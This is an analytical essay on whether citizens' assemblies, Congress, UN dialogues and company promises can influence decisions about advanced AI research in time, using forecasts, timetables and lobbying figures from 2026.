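Historians could list perhaps 60 government and company decisions about new technologies, using archives rather than newspapers so that the list includes decisions that stayed secret. For each one, they would record when the public found out, whether a foreign rival was close behind, and what the decision-makers had intended to do before any debate began. If decisions often differed from the original plan when the public had several months' notice, even with a rival close behind, that would support giving the public more time. If decisions followed the original plan equally often with and without notice, earlier disclosure alone would do little, and the public would also need some power over the people who decide.

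## Whether a debate can finish in time and reach those who decide

Landemore starts her plan with the quickest method because she doubts there is time for anything better. Trump's argument about China implies that America has no time for debate. People who would rely on elected governments also face a deadline, because Congress must pass a law before the decision it is meant to govern. Even a debate that finishes early achieves little if nobody with power has to respond to it.

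### How much time there may be

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By their definition, a company would rather rely on this AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

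The group's main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the increase. This implies that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). In August even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large from AI by November. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3, and the same calculation then gives about 1.2 (1.3 ÷ 1.06). Because the forecast depends so heavily on one uncertain figure for one company, its dates could move later as quickly as they moved earlier. The group's own methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

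Slower forecasts exist, though most are older. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027 at around 6%. That hardly contradicts the November forecast, since such AI could still arrive later that year. The AI Futures Project itself gave slower forecasts until recently. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, with Kokotajlo giving even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The three felt "somewhat more confident" at the time, but changed their minds three months later.

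The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They may be right about hospitals and banks, but a company can hand its own research to AI without waiting for other organisations to adopt it.

An organiser can't wait for the forecasters to agree. If the decision might come at the end of 2027 or the end of 2030, it is safer to plan for 2027, because an assembly can meet again if the decision comes later but can't influence one that has already been made.

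The models also change during a debate. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November.

### How long real processes have taken

President Emmanuel Macron announced France's Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met over seven weekends and made 149 proposals. In July 2016, Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair. It spent five weekends on abortion, its first subject. The 44-table online deliberation in Taiwan that Tang described was about scam adverts that used faked videos of celebrities.

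| Process | Commission to recommendations | Commission to law |
|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | 14 months (April 2019 to June 2020) | 28 months (August 2021) |
| Irish assembly, on abortion | 9 months (July 2016 to April 2017) | 29 months (December 2018), after a referendum in May 2018 |
| Taiwanese online deliberation | Weeks (March 2024) | About four months (July 2024) |

At Anthropic's recent pace, a company would release five or six models between the commissioning of a French-style convention and the resulting law. Taiwan was much faster, but its question was narrow and few voters sympathise with scammers. A rule that cost Taiwan's largest companies billions would probably have taken longer.

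In France and Ireland, the government's response took longer than the citizens' work. Macron replied to the French climate convention within days and accepted all but three of its proposals, but the main law took another 14 months. Anyone who wants a faster process should therefore press ministers for a deadline before cutting the time citizens have to debate.

Sources disagree about how much of the convention's work became policy. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne puts the share at more than 60%, which would be about 90 proposals. He has worked for Missions Publiques, one of the firms that ran the convention. The French environmental news site Reporterre found in March 2021, before the main law passed, that the government had taken up only 10%. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

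The dates explain part of the gap, and the treatment of weakened proposals explains some of it too. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. Only a generous count would include that proposal. Similarly, an AI company could accept an evaluator with the power to halt its work, limit that power to 48 hours, and report that it had followed the citizens' advice.

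### Working backwards from the end of 2027

Suppose Congress must decide by 31 December 2027 whether companies may let AI systems run their research without an outside evaluator who can halt the work. The organisers roughly follow the Irish timetable, taking three months to recruit members and prepare, then giving the members five months to deliberate. The legislators then take four months, as in Taiwan.

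| Stage | Decision due at the end of 2027 | Decision due at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress commissions the assembly | 31 December 2026 | 31 December 2025 |
| Companies and evaluators publish the evidence | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2026 |
| Members vote on recommendations | 31 August 2027 | 31 August 2026 |
| The law passes | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2026 |

Even on this optimistic timetable, the new Congress would start a few days late, because it first meets on 3 January 2027, but it could make up the time. Keeping the evidence current would be harder. METR's finding about the models that Anthropic had on 15 July took 113 days to reach the public. At that speed, members who first met on 31 March would be reading about models from early December. Anthropic might release a new model in April and another in September, after the vote, so the organisers should keep money and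 a date free for an extra session.

If the decision came a year earlier, at the end of 2026, an organiser in early December would have less than four weeks. That would be too little time to choose participants by lottery, hold weekends of debate or pass a law. There would still be time for a poll or a chatbot consultation like Anthropic's, which took a week, but the organisers would have to use questions they had already written. The only quick response would be a promise from a company or an order from the president.

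A decision in mid-2027 would leave time for a better option, a weekend-long deliberative poll of a random sample of people, as in Meta's forums. The results could reach Congress in time for it to hold a hearing, though probably not to pass a law.

### Setting the limits in advance

Advocates of assemblies can reply that citizens don't need to keep up with each model. An assembly could decide once that no company may pass a certain point without specified safeguards, and the limit would apply whether a company reached that point in 2027 or 2035. Xiyue would use assemblies this way in emergencies, and it is the best answer to the complaint that assemblies are slow.

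Setting a limit in advance doesn't remove the deadline, because someone must still adopt the limit before a company reaches it. Someone must also notice when a company gets there. If Anthropic's models did cross the company's early-warning threshold by July, a limit citizens had set in advance would have been of little use before METR's report in November, unless Anthropic had been required to report the crossing at once and stop until somebody had checked.

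Limits also have to hold when keeping them means giving up something valuable. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, according to its critics. A law is harder to drop than a promise, but a legislature can still repeal it, especially if it fears losing a race. Citizens who set a limit for AI they have never seen may also choose badly, much as the royal commission in Collingridge's example worried about the dust thrown up by cars.

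Vergne suggests standing assemblies that can reconvene quickly, with separate juries working at the same time on safety, the economy, rights and global questions. Four juries that each needed five months would take 20 months in sequence but five in parallel. A further jury would resolve conflicts between them. For example, the economic jury might want cheap AI soon, while the safety jury might want it later. The further jury would therefore face the hardest question, and its members would have heard less of the evidence than either of the juries that disagreed.

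### Elections and Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and observers disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI a "newly prominent issue" on which candidates of both parties campaigned. These views are compatible, because candidates can campaign on an issue without winning because of it. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the victory at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

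Polls can support either side of the argument over whether voters care about AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote. But *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called them a crucial or major factor. A voter in Ohio who blames a data centre for her electricity bill could name the cost of living in the first poll and still call data centres a major factor in the second.

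Election results don't resolve the matter either. Two groups critical of the AI industry together campaigned against ten candidates, and all ten lost. But Gage points out that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so many of them would have lost anyway. Researchers could compare the targeted Republicans with Republicans in similar districts whom no AI group had attacked.

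Voters expressed their wishes most clearly in local ballot measures, where they went against data centres in 40 of 41 cases. Hashim reports a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happened, voters who were thinking mainly about land and electricity might slow AI more than any citizens' assembly has. But they would slow medical software as well as dangerous models, and companies could build elsewhere.

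Congress must pass a bill and the president must sign it to turn the national result into rules for frontier models. Hashim expects a bill in the first few months of 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. By WilmerHale's count, the Democrats have at least 55 senators and 256 representatives. They would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, in which senators block a bill by prolonging debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House to override him. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, but Trump has opposed AI regulation for years.

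If Congress or the president does nothing, voters can't punish them until November 2028, ten months after the decision in the example. Congress can investigate sooner. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that lawmakers have promised. The Democrats will control subpoenas from January, and WilmerHale expects questions about how companies test models before release. Hearings could supply evidence to an assembly or anyone else by the spring.

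### The United Nations and the Citizens' Track

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every member state a seat. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with over 2,000 participants (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026, *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*). The Global Network Initiative lists a second Dialogue in New York and a Swiss AI summit, both in 2027.

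The Citizens' Track, the campaign for assemblies in international AI governance, wants global meetings on AI to take account of what citizens conclude elsewhere. Before the first UN Dialogue, Davies (2026) argued in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that it should draw on people's desire to be included. In its white paper, Citizens' Track recommends that the leaders of such meetings create "docking points", spaces to hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations around the world. It also recommends that funders support community assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global meetings. On 31 July, Citizens' Track published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it began designing a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

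The Dialogue's co-chairs and the governments behind them would have to act on this, and they face no penalty beyond criticism if they don't. Even if they do, the Dialogue cannot order a company to stop anything. A community assembly in Uganda might have its conclusions read out in New York without changing any decision at a company in San Francisco. The white paper's expectation that participation will cut through "geopolitical and corporate gridlock" seems too hopeful while neither the US nor the Chinese government has to reply.

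A docking point would be more useful if it included a duty to respond. The co-chairs could, for example, publish a written response to each recommendation within 60 days and list the governments that had declined to comment. Campaigners could then use this record to put pressure on ministers in their own countries. However, the New York meeting is probably the only chance to influence a decision at the end of 2027.

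### A party that takes proposals online

Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future") has given citizens a more direct way to get suggestions to politicians. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, founded the party in 2025. It put its manifesto online and let anyone propose a change, with a chatbot to help turn vague complaints into precise edits. Staff then decided which edits to accept. Anno won a seat in the upper house that July, and in February 2026 the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house.

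This channel is always open, so nobody has to commission it. A nurse could propose a rule on AI research on Monday, and a member of parliament could raise it that week. The party also has a reason to respond, because people it ignores can vote for someone else.

But the party must first accept the idea and then persuade others, because its 11 members can't pass a law on their own. The contributors also choose themselves, as in "GM Nation?", and people who volunteer to edit a manifesto online are unlikely to be typical of Japan. The leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so the Japanese parliament has limited influence over them. An American party that copied the system would have more influence, especially if it asked a random sample of people to discuss the most popular proposals before it adopted them.

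### What companies promise

Companies can act faster than any legislature, so Landemore appeals directly to the people who run them. In an essay that Gardels quotes at length in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late*, she asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to the public and Meta to turn its forums into a permanent institution. Anthropic's new head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, knows how to organise public deliberation, having helped design Engaged California, a state platform on which residents deliberate about AI's effects on work and society.

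Some safety researchers want more than consultation. Geoffrey Irving has called on Anthropic or OpenAI to stop first, alone if necessary, though he accepts that "unilateral pauses can't hold for long". Kokotajlo complains that Amodei proposed pacing but is waiting for others to begin.

It would be up to executives and boards to keep any such promise. If they broke it, employees could resign and customers could leave, but outsiders could not usually force them to comply. Investors might even be pleased, since a pause would delay income at a company like Anthropic, which reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. A regulator can, however, sue a company that deceives consumers about its safeguards. The law firm WilmerHale advises clients to "think carefully" before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the company tells Congress. Companies that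 follow this advice may keep more of their promises, partly because they make fewer.

### Secrecy and the race with China

All these routes fail if a company decides before anyone outside knows there is a decision to make, as has usually happened. The best remedy is a law that requires companies to give notice, or that forbids certain steps until an evaluator has reported. Subpoenas are a weaker substitute because Congress has to know what to ask for.

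Opponents of delay argue that any such law would let China win. Leading the Future, a political group funded by investors and OpenAI's president, holds that regulation helps China. The stag hunt argument is one reply, but it works only if both governments fear a catastrophe enough. Lifland and colleagues give another reply. They think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, in which case rushing would not give America a lasting lead.

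This reply is useful but incomplete, because a company with better security might keep its lead. A supporter of the race could therefore ask for guards and encryption instead of a slowdown. But improving security also takes time, and citizens could deliberate in the meantime. A short delay also need not lose the race. If America were nine months ahead and waited three months for an assembly, it would still be six months ahead, provided that China did not speed up.

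### Lobbying

AI companies are spending far more to influence Washington than they did a few years ago. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as before, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

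These are small sums for such companies, and the election money was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms, and argues that this money drowns out everyone else. Gage counts $72.3 million that AI-focused groups spent on campaigning. The totals differ partly because groups don't spend everything they receive, and because Gage's figure leaves out some kinds of spending.

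Groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry's influence spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the other side, according to Gage. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic had given $40 million to one pro-safety network. Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter and lost every competitive race it entered in November, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). So the industry's investors have not simply bought the result they wanted. But voters who worry about the power of AI companies may not be reassured, because one of those companies paid for much of the opposition to the others.

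Vergne argues that choosing citizens by lot protects an assembly from capture. Lobbyists can't spend years cultivating members if nobody knows who they will be. But they can cultivate the people who pick the experts, or wait until the assembly disbands and lobby the ministers who must respond. The organisers could publish every contact lobbyists have with either group. They could also afford to compete with the lobbyists, since the French convention's initial budget was about €5.4 million, less than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in three months.

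### Fading attention

The American economist Anthony Downs described another danger in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The public becomes alarmed about a problem and expects a quick solution, then gradually loses interest after learning what people would have to give up to solve it. Public concern about AI could follow the same path. Even in the autumn of 2026, few voters rank AI as their top issue, and many who want safeguards have not yet heard what they might have to give up for them.

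Hashim and colleagues are more optimistic because a small group that cares intensely can still swing an election, as it can over abortion. AI may also stay in the news because new models keep coming out and accidents keep happening, though people can get used to accidents.

Downs noticed that the institutions people create while they are alarmed often outlast the alarm. The permanent committee on gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is an example. This is a reason to commission an assembly while the subject is prominent and to write the date of the government's reply into the commission, so that ministers can't delay it until public interest fades.

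### What would settle the point

One legislature could commission an assembly on a key decision and promise to reply to each recommendation within four months. Independent judges would record how many proposals it had adopted in full, weakened or rejected, and evaluators would record whether any company had taken the decision in the meantime. If the government replied first and adopted proposals it had previously opposed, advocates of assemblies could say their method is fast enough and reaches those who decide. If the company decided first, legislators should set limits in advance or require notice. If the reply came in time but changed nothing, a faster process would not help, and campaigners would do better to spend their money on elections.
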